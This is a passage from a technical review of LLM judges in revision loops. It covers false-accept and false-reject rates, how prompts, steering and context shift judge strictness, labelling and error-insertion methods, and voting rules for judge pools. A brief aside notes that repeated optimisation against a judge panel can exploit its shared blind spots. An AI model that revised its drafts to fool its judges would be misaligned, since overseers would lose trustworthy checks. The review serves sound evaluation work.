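| Ministral-3-14B | 69.1% | 62.6% | 3.1% | 4.3% |

The researchers repeated the test with five wordings of the request. Compared with the control, the earlier repair lowered false alarms by 2.8 to 11.5 points in all 15 combinations of model and wording. Compared with no earlier exchange, the cutoff became more lenient in all 15. Thirteen of these shifts remained significant after correction for multiple tests, but none of the changes in d did. A small improvement in d is still possible, because the test for d was only half as sensitive and 13 of the 15 estimates were positive.

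The extra leniency helped because many of the false alarms were baseless. Mazaheri and Mazaheri checked 50 of Ministral's false alarms by hand and found that 41 were wrong, eight were defensible on a stricter reading, and one probably reflected an error in the benchmark. With the writer and reviser assumed above, a loop with Ministral as judge would lose 3.3 points without the earlier repair and still lose 2.4 points with it. With the judge at its best cutoff, the loop would gain about 2.7 points.

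A direct instruction did not always have a larger effect. When the prompt warned that errors were rare and that reviewers were criticized more for false reports than for missed errors, false alarms fell by 13.9 points for Ministral and 4.1 for Qwen3.6-27B. They fell by only 1.8 points for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which could be chance. An earlier repair does not make every model more lenient either. It raised false alarms by 1.6 points for one of two Gemma models that the researchers had excluded from the main study because their false-alarm rates did not change with such instructions.

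Text attached to the draft can also move the cutoff. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) had 14 models judge 96 wrong and 84 correct answers to questions about images. Adding a plain explanation cut the average rejection rate from 42% to 30% for wrong answers and from 23% to 13% for correct ones. The average cutoff fell by 0.39 with no clear change in average d, although d rose for some judges and fell for others. Overall accuracy dropped by less than two points, so accuracy alone would not have shown most of the change.

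*Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found a shift in the other direction, towards strictness. Five models judged restaurant recommendations against customer reviews, which always included the evidence needed to spot a wrong recommendation. As the recommending assistant went from saying nothing about its work to listing in detail the checks it claimed to have made, the judges' average false-reject rate rose from 39% to 60%. They caught at least 99% of the wrong recommendations throughout. Accuracy fell from 80% to 70%, while d was about the same or slightly higher.

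The effect varied widely by model. Two Claude models changed little, but Qwen3-next-80B went from rejecting 58% of correct recommendations to rejecting nearly all of them. Some of the false alarms occurred because reviews did not name the restaurant. With the longest account, adding the names lowered false alarms by 21 to 32 points in the three most affected models. Chen and colleagues calculate that, with equal numbers of right and wrong recommendations, the stricter setting is worthwhile only if a missed error is about 15 times as harmful as a false alarm. Their experiment and the one with images used different tasks, models and explanations, so it is unclear which difference determines whether an explanation makes a judge lenient or strict.

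A designer can also change the cutoff by telling the judge how common errors are. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, asked models whether a person or an AI had written German texts, and raised the stated share of AI texts from 20% to 80%. The cutoff moved reliably in all 14 comparisons where the answers varied enough for a fair test, while d moved reliably in only three. Five of the six models trained as assistants overreacted, shifting 1.3 to 3.9 times as much as they should have under probability theory. A judge told that most drafts are correct may likewise become too lenient.

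Rewriting the rubric can also change many verdicts. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026), replacing a strict rubric with a lenient one changed between 32% and 70.5% of verdicts, depending on the model, and almost every change was from "unsafe" to "safe".

Steering changes a model's strictness without changing the prompt, by adding a fixed pattern to the model's internal activity. In *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), steering Qwen3-8B to be stricter reduced the number of errors it missed in mathematics solutions by up to a third. Steering it to be more lenient reduced its false rejections by up to 57%. When the same steering was applied to every solution, reducing one type of mistake increased the other.

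Whether such a shift helps depends on where the judge starts. In *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied how models decide whether a situation calls for action, which is also a yes-or-no judgment with two kinds of error. Steering five models towards action lowered balanced accuracy (the average of accuracy on cases that call for action and accuracy on cases that don't) in 12 of 25 combinations of model and benchmark. When the researchers used 50 labelled examples from each benchmark to choose the direction and strength of the steering, balanced accuracy fell in only one combination.

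### What improves discrimination

Training on correct labels can make a model better at distinguishing cases where it should act from cases where it shouldn't. Dong and colleagues trained four models on labelled examples of when to act. Accuracy on new examples from the same test rose by 17 to 24 points, because d increased and the cutoff improved. When they trained the models to imitate steered copies of themselves, accuracy rose by only one to five points, and d did not change significantly. The improvement from labels did not carry over reliably to other benchmarks, so a judge trained on one kind of draft may not be better at judging another.

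Labelled examples in the prompt can also help. In Laubrock's tests, 16 examples reliably raised d in eight of 11 model conditions on chat messages and in four of six on textbook summaries. Using only two examples made little difference.

Steering can reduce both kinds of mistake if it varies from draft to draft. Zhou and colleagues trained a small classifier to estimate from the judge's internal activity whether a solution was correct. They then made the judge stricter on solutions the classifier rated as probably wrong and more lenient on those it rated as probably right. They tested this on hard competition problems with FARE-20B, a model trained as a judge. The share of errors it correctly identified rose from 29% to 37%, and the share of correct solutions it accepted rose from 76% to 81%. A single change in cutoff could not have improved both rates. The classifier helped because it supplied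 information that the judge's verdict did not fully reflect.

### Prompts that change both at once

Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* that a stricter prompt, besides moving the judge's cutoff, may make it worse at telling answers apart. They add that showing the judge's ability stayed the same requires an equivalence test, because failing to find a difference is not enough.

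In the main experiment, judges compared a good answer with a bad one on 102 questions and could declare a tie. A strict prompt lowered the share of correct choices from 82% to 59% for Qwen2.5-32B and from 87% to 79% for Qwen3.6-35B. The researchers also gave the judges pairs of identical answers to test whether they would wrongly pick a winner. Neither judge did so with either prompt, so the strict prompt had no measurable benefit on that test to offset the loss.

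The same request can also affect two models differently. Zhou and colleagues tested a prompt that asked for a more critical review of solutions to MATH problems. With this prompt, Qwen3-1.7B correctly identified 18% of errors, up from 15%, but accepted only 58% of correct solutions, down from 84%. Qwen3-8B improved on both measures, correctly identifying 67% of errors, up from 58%, and accepting 85% of correct solutions, up from 83%.

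In *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, Cacioli (2026) tested whether changing the temperature, the setting that controls randomness in a model's word choice, would move only the cutoff. Three models with seven or eight billion parameters each answered 8,000 factual questions at seven temperatures, giving 168,000 answers in total. As evidence that an answer was correct, Cacioli used the average log-probability that the model gave to the answer's words.

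Between the lowest and highest temperatures, the cutoff moved and the area under the ROC curve grew by 0.07 to 0.15. Before collecting the data, Cacioli had predicted that the area would not change. The models had not become more knowledgeable, and on one set of questions the accuracy of the base version of Llama-3-8B fell from 59% to 34%. Temperature affects which answers the model gives as well as the probabilities attached to them, so changing it does not change the cutoff alone.

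A prompt that asked for caution also changed more than strictness. It moved the cutoff by at most 0.11, lowered the study's measure of separation by 0.11 to 0.25, and led the two instruction-tuned models to refuse 8% and 11% of questions. Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, came closer to changing only strictness. On the same set of questions, the tuned and base versions of Llama-3-8B differed by 0.48 in cutoff but only 0.06 in separation. These results describe models' confidence in their own answers, so they are only indirect evidence about judges of drafts.

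Cacioli also found that the evidence for correct answers was more spread out than the evidence for wrong ones in all 42 combinations of model, question set and temperature. If judges of drafts share this pattern, a change in strictness can look like a change in ability under the equal-spread formula. Suppose the evidence for wrong drafts has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, while the evidence for correct drafts has a mean and a standard deviation of 1.5. With the cutoff at 0, FA is 50% and FR is 16%, so the formula gives d = 1.0. With the cutoff at 1.5, FA is 7% and FR is 50%, so it gives d = 1.5. A stricter prompt that only moved the cutoff would therefore appear to have made the judge 50% better. Comparing whole ROC curves avoids this mistake, but it requires the judge to give graded scores instead of a yes or no.

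## Measuring the judge inside the loop

A loop's own records show which drafts the judge accepted, but not which ones were correct. Rearranged, the earlier formula for the pass rate becomes the one that Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, uses:

pass rate = FA + J × q.

Suppose 80% of drafts are correct and the judge has an FA of 40% and an FR of 10%. J is then 0.5 and the pass rate is 80%. If a new writer gets only 70% of drafts right, but its mistakes raise FA to 80%, J falls to 0.1 and the pass rate rises to 87%. A drop in the pass rate from 80% to 70% would be just as ambiguous, because it could mean that only 60% of drafts are now correct or that FR has risen to 22.5%.

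For first drafts, the trigger rate is one minus the pass rate, so it has the same problem. Even if q is known, one equation can't determine both FA and FR. When 80% of drafts are correct, the trigger rate stays the same if FA rises by four points and FR rises by one. Both judges below send back 10 of 100 drafts. The gain assumes that the reviser fixes half of the wrong drafts it receives and breaks a quarter of the correct ones.

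| | First judge | Second judge |
|---|---|---|
| FA | 50% | 90% |
| FR | 0% | 10% |
| Wrong drafts sent back | 10 | 2 |
| Correct drafts sent back | 0 | 8 |
| J | 0.5 | 0 |
| Evaluator ceiling | 90% | 82% |
| Gain from one round, in points | +5 | −1 |

### Labelling a sample of first drafts

The most direct way to measure the judge is to take a random sample of first drafts, have people or reliable tests label each one correct or wrong, and compare the labels with the judge's verdicts. The sample must include drafts the judge accepted, because those contain the errors it missed. The drafts should also come from the writer used in the loop. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) likewise bases the false-accept rate on the worker's actual errors.

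The precision of FA depends on the number of wrong drafts in the sample, not on the sample's total size. With n wrong drafts, the standard error is

√[FA × (1 − FA) / n].

The original crash-query judge accepted 33 of 55 wrong results, an FA of 0.60 with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.47 to 0.72. If 80% of drafts are correct, the ceiling could therefore be between about 86% and 91%.

Finding 55 wrong drafts takes about 275 labels when 80% of drafts are correct, and about 1,100 when 95% are. Measuring the judge therefore takes more labels when the writer is better. Halving the standard error takes four times as many labels. If several drafts answer the same task, the true uncertainty is larger than the formula gives, because their errors tend to be correlated.

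A small rate of labelling errors can also distort the measured FA substantially. Suppose a judge with an FA of 40% and an FR of 5% reviews 80 correct and 20 wrong drafts, and a labeller mislabels 5% of each kind. The labeller marks 23 drafts as wrong, but four of them are correct, and the judge accepts nearly all of those four. This raises the measured FA from 40% to about 50%.

Such label errors are likely in practice. In the web-agent data that Li analysed, two experts agreed on only 89% of the runs that both had labelled. Li also had GPT-5.5 review a sample of program changes that had failed their tests, giving it the official solution but not the test results or the judges' verdicts. Its review contradicted the test result for 41 of 175 changes that most judges had accepted, but for only 2 of 69 that every judge had rejected. GPT-5.5 may be wrong too, but the pattern suggests that apparent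 missed errors should be rechecked before they are counted against the judge.

### Inserting errors into correct drafts

When natural errors are rare, a tester can add them deliberately. Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, started with 193 verified runs of tasks in electronic health records, most of them by AI agents. Ghafouri then made 416 copies, each with one known error, such as another patient's record, a dose ten times too high or a missing laboratory check. Six open-weight models judged the originals and the copies separately.

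Each faulty copy has a correct original, so J can be calculated directly as the share of faulty copies flagged minus the share of their originals flagged. Judges that saw only the task and the final answer flagged 56% of the correct runs and about the same share of the faulty ones, so J was roughly zero. Counting only the errors caught would have made these judges look useful. When the judges also saw the agent's actions and the records it had retrieved, they flagged 7% of correct runs, and J rose to 0.81 for errors that left the final answer unchanged and 0.68 for those that changed it.

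Knowing the errors also lets researchers calculate FA for each type of error. The judges had the most trouble with clinical values that the agent had reported incorrectly. Only MedGemma, a model tuned for medicine, missed potentially dangerous overdoses. An average over all errors would hide such a weakness.

However, a test set full of inserted errors can make a judge that rejects almost everything look accurate. In *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (Asgari, Ying and colleagues, 2026), models graded security reports on synthetic cloud systems against checklists. With one model-written checklist, the judge caught 98.6% of flawed reports but passed only 5.6% of correct ones. Its accuracy is 89% on a set where nine in ten reports are flawed, but 52% on a balanced set. Most false alarms came from demands that were not part of the task, such as advice on how to fix each problem.

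Inserted errors also test the judge only on flaws the tester thought of. A checklist written by hand caught all 60 inserted flaws in the reports, but none of the 12 cases in which a report left out a real risk that its author had not planned for. Testing the judge on natural errors in labelled drafts checks whether it misses flaws the tester didn't anticipate.

The model that wrote the checklist also can't supply the correct verdicts for testing it. On test reports the model wrote itself, the judge's verdicts matched the intended ones in 71 or 72 of 72 cases, because the model had written its "good" reports to the same mistaken standard as the checklist. The checklist still passed only 5.6% of the reports that were actually correct. After one revision based on 36 labelled reports, it passed 81% to 83% of correct reports and caught as many flawed ones as before.

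### Including unusual but correct drafts

To measure false alarms properly, the test set needs correct drafts that differ from the expected solution. *UI-Mate* (2026), a report from Tencent's Hy Frontier Team on an agent that operates computers, describes a pair of probes that test for both kinds of error:

- A *hard-negative probe* changes a successful result into a plausible but wrong one, which the evaluator should reject.
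- An *alternative-positive probe* completes the task in a different legitimate way, which the evaluator should accept.

If the task is to add a total to a spreadsheet, for example, a hard negative could leave the last row out of the total. An alternative positive could use a sum formula where the reference solution adds the cells one by one.

The team uses the probes on programs that score training tasks, but the method also applies to judges in a revision loop. If an evaluator fails either probe, the task is repaired and must then pass both, in case the repair has only made the evaluator stricter or more lenient.

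*AgentSynth* (2025) reports a similar test of a language-model verifier. The verifier accepted 12% of near misses (FA), such as a file in a wrong but similar-looking folder, and rejected 6% of harmless variants (FR), such as a resized window or extra tabs. FR is probably higher in ordinary use, because an unfamiliar solution is harder to recognise as acceptable than a resized window. Ghafouri's 60 harmless edits, such as reordered fields, are a similarly mild test.

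### Comparing the loop with its controls

A full test of the judge measures both its error rates and how much it adds to the loop. To measure what it adds, the tester saves one set of first drafts and processes it in three ways: with no revision, with revision of every draft but no judge, and with the full loop. Using the same drafts each time keeps differences in first-draft quality from affecting the comparison.

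Without the forced-revision control, gains from revision itself can be mistaken for gains from the judge's feedback. In the IFEval tests in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, for example, a bare instruction to revise produced all but about one point of the gain seen with the informed judge's feedback. Another control is to revise as many drafts as the loop does, but choose them at random. If the loop does no better than this control, the judge's choice of drafts adds nothing, even if revision itself helps.

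In *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, Tanveer (2026) used the same 100 first answers to olympiad mathematics problems under four conditions. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite wrote the answers and made one revision to each answer the judge rejected. The study had no forced-revision control, but it tracked the outcome of every rejection.

| Judge | FA | FR | Repairs | Regressions | False alarms that changed nothing | Final accuracy |
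|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | – | – | 52% |
| The writer itself | 15% | 35% | 9 | 3 | 15 | 58% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 44% | 2% | 12 | 0 | 1 | 64% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96% | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 52% |

With the writer as its own judge, the judge rejected 18 of 52 correct answers. The reviser repeated its original answer in 15 of those cases and changed the other three, all of which became wrong. If all 18 had become wrong, accuracy would have ended at 43%. Regressions can therefore be rare because the reviser leaves rejected answers unchanged, even when the judge often rejects correct work. A reviser that changed its answers more often in response to the same false rejections would make more correct answers wrong.

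J is just over 0.5 for both of the first two judges, so it would not have predicted the difference in repairs. The reviser fixed 9 of the 41 wrong answers that the writer rejected when it acted as judge, and 12 of the 27 that gpt-oss-20b rejected. With Llama as judge, the loop was inactive but still doubled the number of tokens used.

The results are from a small pilot, and the three judges saw only the last 2,000 characters of each solution. The program also counted the 16% of gpt-oss-20b's reviews that were unreadable as acceptances, so part of that judge's FA may come from a technical fault. Recording failed reviews as a separate category avoids this problem.

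Repairs and regressions need separate counts because a net figure can hide both. *SIRIS* (2026) tests whether models can tell when errors in a simulator undermine a recommendation. When GPT-5.6 Terra reviewed its own choices in that test, it corrected 17 and made 15 new errors, for a gain of one point. A loop with two repairs and no regressions would have the same net result, but it would need to find or fix more errors, while Terra's review mainly needs to stop changing correct answers to wrong ones.

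*Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) reports that repair guided by a language model's diagnosis broke 1,006 of 8,559 initially correct specifications (11.8%), more than it fixed. In a loop that revises only rejected drafts, the share of initially correct drafts that end up broken is FR × D, so it can't show whether the judge or the reviser is at fault. Forced revision measures D alone, which Zhang reports as the "harm rate".

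The two counts also help show whether a gain could be luck. McNemar's test, the usual test for paired results, uses only the drafts whose correctness changed. Twelve repairs against no regressions would be very unlikely by chance (p = 0.0005), but nine against three would not be (p = 0.15). Tanveer's data therefore don't establish that self-review helped. They also don't establish that gpt-oss-20b was the better judge in terms of final accuracy, since that difference could also be chance (p = 0.24).

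### When the writer changes

A judge's measured error rate depends on which agent's work it is judging. Li tested this using 15 evaluators' scores for 1,106 expert-labelled runs by four web agents. All 15 evaluators accepted failed runs by the strongest agent, built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, more often than other agents' failed runs on the same tasks, by an average of five percentage points. They all accepted the weakest agent's failures less often. Four agents are too few to establish that evaluators accept stronger agents' failures more often (p = 0.17), so Li looked for this trend in a larger set of coding agents.

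That set had 35 configurations of one coding agent, each of which attempted the same 250 software issues and solved between 20% and 78% of them. Three models judged the program changes, and the benchmark's tests supplied the labels. The FA of GPT-6 Sol ranged from 2% to 69% depending on the agent, and the other two judges' rates varied even more. On the same issues, all three judges accepted failures from the stronger half of the agents 21 to 26 percentage points more often than failures from the weaker half. J was lower for stronger agents because the judges recognized more of their correct changes, but not enough to offset the extra missed errors.

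Li found the same pattern in eight configurations of another coding agent, OpenHands, though on the same issues. The agents' descriptions of their work can't explain it, since the judges saw only the issue and the code change. In a separate randomised test, adding the agent's final message changed FA by less than two points on average. The most natural explanation is that better agents make mistakes that look more like correct work, which would also account for Iyengar's results with programming problems. However, Li's data show only an association, not its cause.

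Changing the writer can also raise the false-reject rate. In simulated customer-service conversations, GPT-6 Sol, the judge, rejected Claude 3.5 Sonnet's successes 23 percentage points more often than GPT-4o's on the same tasks. The written policy prohibited agents from calling a tool and replying to the customer in the same turn. Claude broke this rule in every conversation, but the benchmark checked only the final state of the database. GPT-6 Sol cited the rule in about a third of its explanations for rejecting Claude's successes and in none of those for rejecting GPT-4o's. The judge's standard was arguably better than the benchmark's, but the difference showed only with an agent that regularly broke the rule.

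Using the old writer's error rates for the new one can therefore be worse than using none. The pass-rate equation gives an estimate of the share of correct drafts:

q = (pass rate − FA) / J.

Suppose a judge had an FA of 60% and an FR of 10% with the old writer, so J was 0.3. The new writer gets 70% of drafts right, but its errors raise FA to 70%, and the pass rate is 84%. With the old rates, the formula gives (0.84 − 0.60) / 0.3, or 80% correct, so the designer would expect a ceiling of 88% instead of the real 79%. The change in FA added three points to the pass rate, and dividing by a J of 0.3 made the estimate of correct drafts ten points too high.

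Li measured the effect on 20 pairs of successive coding-agent versions. Without correction, the judges' estimates of the difference between versions were off by 3.8 points on average. Correcting the estimates with the old version's rates increased the average error to 19.5 points and made the estimate worse in 59 of 60 combinations of judge and pair.

Some teams monitor a judge by having it rescore a fixed set of labelled outputs. This can reveal that the judge has changed, for instance after a provider's update, but not that a new writer makes errors the judge misses, because the set contains none of the new writer's drafts. Li recommends labelling a random sample of current outputs at each release, with 40 tasks as a rough minimum. Using the judge's verdicts alongside the labels does little to reduce the labelling needed. With 80 labelled tasks, adding the verdicts narrowed the confidence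 interval for the difference between two coding agents by only about 5%.

### Calibrating judges with ten labels

Many teams will have far fewer labels than these tests require. In *Self-Designed Evaluators and Warm Memory for Long-Horizon Agents*, Asgari, Kiciman and colleagues (2026) studied how useful just ten labels can be, using benchmark labels on ten tasks in place of an expert's verdicts. Their agent's own model, GPT-5.5, designed one to three judges for each type of work, and the agent retried a task once if these judges rejected its first attempt.

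The procedure used six of the ten tasks to propose a change and four to decide whether to accept it. It first excluded any judge that objected more often to correct attempts than to wrong ones, on the principle that a judge that can't tell them apart only adds retries. It then tried different sets of the remaining judges, with different thresholds and rules for combining scores. To be accepted, a change had to match more of the four tasks' labels than the original design did, without objecting to more correct attempts or passing more wrong ones.

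The only proposal that passed was for retail customer service. The procedure removed a judge that guarded against policy violations, and agreement on the deciding tasks rose from 66.7% to 83.3%. Four labels can't produce these percentages, which match four and five out of six. If there were six tasks, the proposal passed because of a single task.

The researchers later ran the resulting judges on 40 to 158 tasks of each type. The table gives the judges' error rates and how much retrying increased the agent's success.

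| Type of work | Result of calibration | FA | FR | J | Gain from retrying, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline service | Change rejected | 39% | 26% | 0.35 | +1.5 |
| Retail service | One judge removed | 53% | 25% | 0.22 | +1.0 |
| Telecom service | Original kept | 13% | 23% | 0.64 | +4.6 |
| Everyday apps | Original kept | 29% | 23% | 0.48 | +1.5 |

The retail judge still accepted more than half of the failures after calibration. The original airline, telecom and app judges had each agreed with all four deciding labels, yet the airline judges later accepted 39% of failures and rejected 26% of successes. Perfect agreement on four tasks is weak evidence of accuracy, since a judge that is right 70% of the time would get all four right about a quarter of the time.

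Across five repeats, agents with calibrated judges scored two points higher on average than agents with uncalibrated ones. The labels probably did not cause this gain. It averaged 3.2 points on the app tasks, where calibration had changed nothing, and only 0.8 on customer service, where calibration had made its only change. The model designed new uncalibrated judges for each repeat, so the difference may largely reflect which designs it happened to produce.

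## Pools of several judges

A judge pool is a group of judges that all check the same draft, plus a rule for combining their verdicts into one decision. Changing the rule can make the pool far more lenient or far stricter, even with the same judges.

### Rules for combining verdicts

| Rule | The loop revises the draft when |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | more than half of the judges reject it |
| Single veto | at least one judge rejects it |
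| Minority veto | a set number of judges reject it, such as 4 of 14 |
| Unanimous rejection | every judge rejects it |
| Averaged scores | the mean or median score is below a threshold |
| Weighted votes | the rejections outweigh the acceptances, with some votes counting for more |
| Escalation | the judges disagree, and a further judge or a person then rejects it |

A loop that requires unanimous *acceptance* uses a single veto, which is the strictest voting rule. Unanimous *rejection* is the most lenient.

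Escalation to a third judge can give the same outcome as a majority vote of three, while running the third judge only when the first two disagree. *One note in three* (2026), an audit of medical notes written by AI, used this approach. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 reviewed each suspected error, and GPT-5.4 settled any split. *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deceptive behaviour by AI agents, instead collects three verdicts on every case, accepts the majority verdict, and flags any split for a person to review.

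Several other procedures resemble pools of judges. Asking one judge repeatedly gives several verdicts, but they all reflect the same judge's tendencies. *JAF* (Garg, Cheezum and colleagues, 2026) varies this by showing the judge different related cases on each pass. In a debate, judges read each other's arguments before they vote, so their final verdicts are not independent. A vote among candidate answers, such as the five queries in CrashDB-QA+, chooses a draft without judging whether it is good enough. *N-Critics* (2023) pooled feedback instead of verdicts, collecting critiques from several models, including the one that wrote the draft, to guide its revision.

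### Three independent judges

Suppose three judges each have an FA of 0.60 and an FR of 0.07, about the same as the original crash-query judge. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so that one judge's mistake on a draft doesn't make the others more likely to err on it. A majority accepts a wrong draft if two or three judges accept it, which happens with probability

3 × 0.6² × 0.4 + 0.6³ = 0.648.

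If any judge can veto a draft, a wrong draft passes only when all three accept it, so FA is 0.6³, or 0.216. But a correct draft also needs all three to accept it, so FR rises to 1 − 0.93³, or 0.196. The table applies each rule to 55 wrong and 242 correct drafts, the numbers in the crash-query test.

| Rule | FA | FR | Errors caught | False alarms | Trigger rate | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
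| One judge | 60% | 7% | 22 | 17 | 13% | 89% |
| Majority of three | 65% | 1.4% | 19 | 3 | 8% | 88% |
| Single veto | 22% | 20% | 43 | 47 | 30% | 96% |
| Unanimous rejection | 94% | 0.03% | 4 | 0 | 1% | 83% |

The loop revises less often with a majority vote, which removes most of the false alarms but also misses more errors than one judge would. If the three judges were identical, every rule would give the results in the first row.

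In general, if each of three independent judges makes a certain error with probability p, a majority vote changes the rate of that error by

p(1 − p)(2p − 1).

Majority voting makes an error less common if each judge makes it less than half the time, and more common if each makes it more than half the time. Larger pools strengthen both effects. Over 1,083 runs, verifiers in *TeamBench* (2026), a test of agents working in teams, accepted 49.4% of faulty work and rejected 6.6% of valid work. A majority of three such verifiers with independent errors would still accept 49% of the faulty work, but would reject only about 1% of the valid work.

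The condition also applies to each draft separately. A pool with a low average FA may still contain judges that all tend to accept one kind of wrong draft, and voting makes that kind more likely to pass. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) shows the same effect when one model is asked the same question repeatedly. On the fifth of checklist items where the model was usually wrong, a single verdict was right 10.5% of the time, and a majority vote of seven verdicts was right 2.4% of the time. Part of that drop arises because the researchers used the same verdicts to sort the items.

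### Choosing a rule for a loop

The best rule depends on the reviser as well as the judges. In the example, an acceptance multiplies the odds that a draft is correct by 0.93/0.60, or 1.55, while a rejection divides them by 0.40/0.07, or 5.7, so one rejection is stronger evidence than two acceptances. But most drafts are correct to begin with, so a draft that only one of the three judges rejects is still correct 65% of the time, compared with 17% if two reject it.

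Under the R / (R + D) threshold for rejected drafts, a single veto gains more correct answers than a majority vote in this example when D is less than 0.54 times R. If the reviser fixes half of the wrong drafts it receives (R = 0.5) and breaks a quarter of the correct ones (D = 0.25), one round gains about ten correct answers with a single veto, nine with a majority vote and seven with one judge. If it breaks 40% of the correct ones (D = 0.4), the gains are about three, eight and four, respectively.

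The same reasoning applies to judges of different quality if their votes are weighted. If errors are independent, the best weight for each verdict is the logarithm of the factor by which it changes the odds that the output is correct, so an acceptance from a lenient judge gets little weight. Calculating these weights requires estimates of each judge's FA and FR.

Averaged scores can do better than votes because they preserve the difference between a narrow rejection and a confident one. In the bell-curve model from signal detection theory, averaging three judges with independent errors multiplies their sensitivity, d, by √3. For the judges in the example, d rises from 1.2 to 2.1. If the threshold is set to give the same false-reject rate as the single veto, the average would accept about 10% of wrong drafts instead of 22%. This assumes the judges give informative scores and use the scale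 in similar ways.

Escalation can save human work, but it can't catch errors that the judges all make. Suppose two of the judges check every draft and an infallible person decides whenever they disagree. The person would review 58 of the 297 drafts, which would bring FR down to 0.5%. FA would still be 36%, because both judges would accept 20 of the 55 wrong drafts and the person would never see them. Two identical judges would never disagree, so the person would review no drafts.

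### Fourteen judges of programming feedback

*Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) tested a pool of 14 models. The models wrote feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students, and each model then judged the feedback from all 14. People labelled the comments from six of the models, about 6,000 in all, and found about 7.5% of them invalid.

Most of the judges accepted more than 96% of valid comments but caught less than 25% of invalid ones. As expected with such lenient judges, a majority vote did not help much, catching only 19.2% of invalid comments. A minority veto, which rejected a comment if at least four judges did, caught 30.9% and still accepted 95.5% of valid comments.

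All 14 judges missed the same 26% of invalid comments. If each had independently accepted 75% of invalid comments, all 14 would have missed only about 2%. Even letting a single judge veto a comment would not have caught that 26%. It would also have rejected many valid comments, because the judges unanimously accepted only 58% of them, although missing replies may explain some of the other 42%.

Shared errors can hurt some rules but help a majority vote. If the 14 judges had erred independently, each with an FA of 75%, a majority vote would have accepted about 96% of invalid comments, but Jain and colleagues observed 81%. Apparently, some flaws were obvious to most of the judges, so the majority caught them, while other flaws were missed by every judge.

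In a loop, the minority veto might still do harm. Out of 1,000 comments, it would flag about 23 of the 75 invalid ones and 42 of the 925 valid ones. Revising these would improve the total only if D were below about 0.56 times R. The researchers also chose the threshold of four using labelled comments, so the rule may do slightly worse on new data.

The main aim was to estimate what share of each writer's comments were valid. After repairs to unreadable replies, the largest error in these estimates was 4.8 percentage points with a majority vote and 2.8 with the minority veto. A regression reduced the largest error to 1.2 points. It applied the pass-rate equation to all 196 writer-judge pairs and used human labels for five writers to estimate the judges' error rates.

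The regression estimates how often a writer is right but doesn't identify which drafts are wrong, so a loop can't use it to choose what to revise. It also assumes that a judge's error rates are the same for every writer, but in Li's tests with coding agents, judges missed more errors from the stronger agents.

### Judges that make the same mistakes

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured how much shared errors reduce the value of a pool. Nine models from seven developers judged 1,000 items from each of three datasets, two of which ask whether one sentence follows from another. The correct label for each item was the majority view of 100 people.

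If the average correlation between two judges' errors is φ, then k judges are worth about

k / [1 + (k − 1)φ]

independent ones. On the main dataset φ was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth 2.2. Even an unlimited number with the same correlation would be worth only 1/φ, or 2.6. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item.

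| Dataset | Best single judge | Majority of nine |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 71.8% | 72.0% |
| SNLI | 84.2% | 77.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 91.2% | 88.7% |

On MNLI, Kohli estimated that nine independent judges with the same individual error rates would have been right about 94% of the time. Established methods of weighting the votes closed at most 11% of the gaps between panels' actual accuracy and such estimates, even with access to the correct labels. Agreement was also weaker evidence than it appeared, since the nine judges were wrong 9% of the time when they all gave the same label on MNLI.

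A team without labelled examples can't tell which judge is best, so a pool may still be safer than an arbitrary choice. Some of the shared errors may also be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, but differences in how much people disagreed about an item explained only about 7% of the gap on MNLI.

When any one judge can reject a draft, a pool works best if its judges miss different errors but raise false alarms on the same correct drafts. The pool then has more chances to catch each error, and its false alarms don't add up across judges. A single overall correlation combines these two kinds of overlap, so a designer needs to measure overlap on wrong drafts and on correct drafts separately.

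In *Cherry-pick Override* (2026), three judges checked factual claims and could report that the evidence conflicted. The majority wrongly chose a side in 27 cases where the evidence conflicted. All three judges chose a side in 14 of these cases, and in the other 13 the majority outvoted a judge who had not. Giving each judge a veto, so that any one of them could flag a conflict, raised the share of conflicts found from 77% to 89% but lowered accuracy on claims with a clear answer from 78% to 67%.

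Judges from different developers are not necessarily independent. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) warns that a varied panel can still share a preference for long or familiar-sounding text, and that repeated optimisation against the same panel can expose its shared blind spots. A loop that keeps revising an answer until a pool of judges accepts it carries some of this risk.

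### Voting rules that allow for dependence

An ordinary vote counts two judges who always agree as two opinions, so in a pool of three, those two would decide every case. Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, correct for this redundancy with the Ising model, which physicists developed to describe how neighbouring particles in a magnet tend to line up.

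Let vⱼ be 1 if judge j accepts a draft and 0 if it rejects it. For correct drafts, the model makes the probability of a set of votes proportional to

exp(Σ hⱼvⱼ + Σ Wⱼₖvⱼvₖ),

where the second sum runs over pairs of judges. It uses the same form, with its own values, for wrong drafts. The number hⱼ describes judge j's tendency to accept, and Wⱼₖ describes how strongly judges j and k tend to accept together. If the W values are the same for correct and wrong drafts, the best rule is a weighted vote with weights and a threshold fitted to allow for the dependence. If they differ, the best rule must also take account of which pairs of judges agree.

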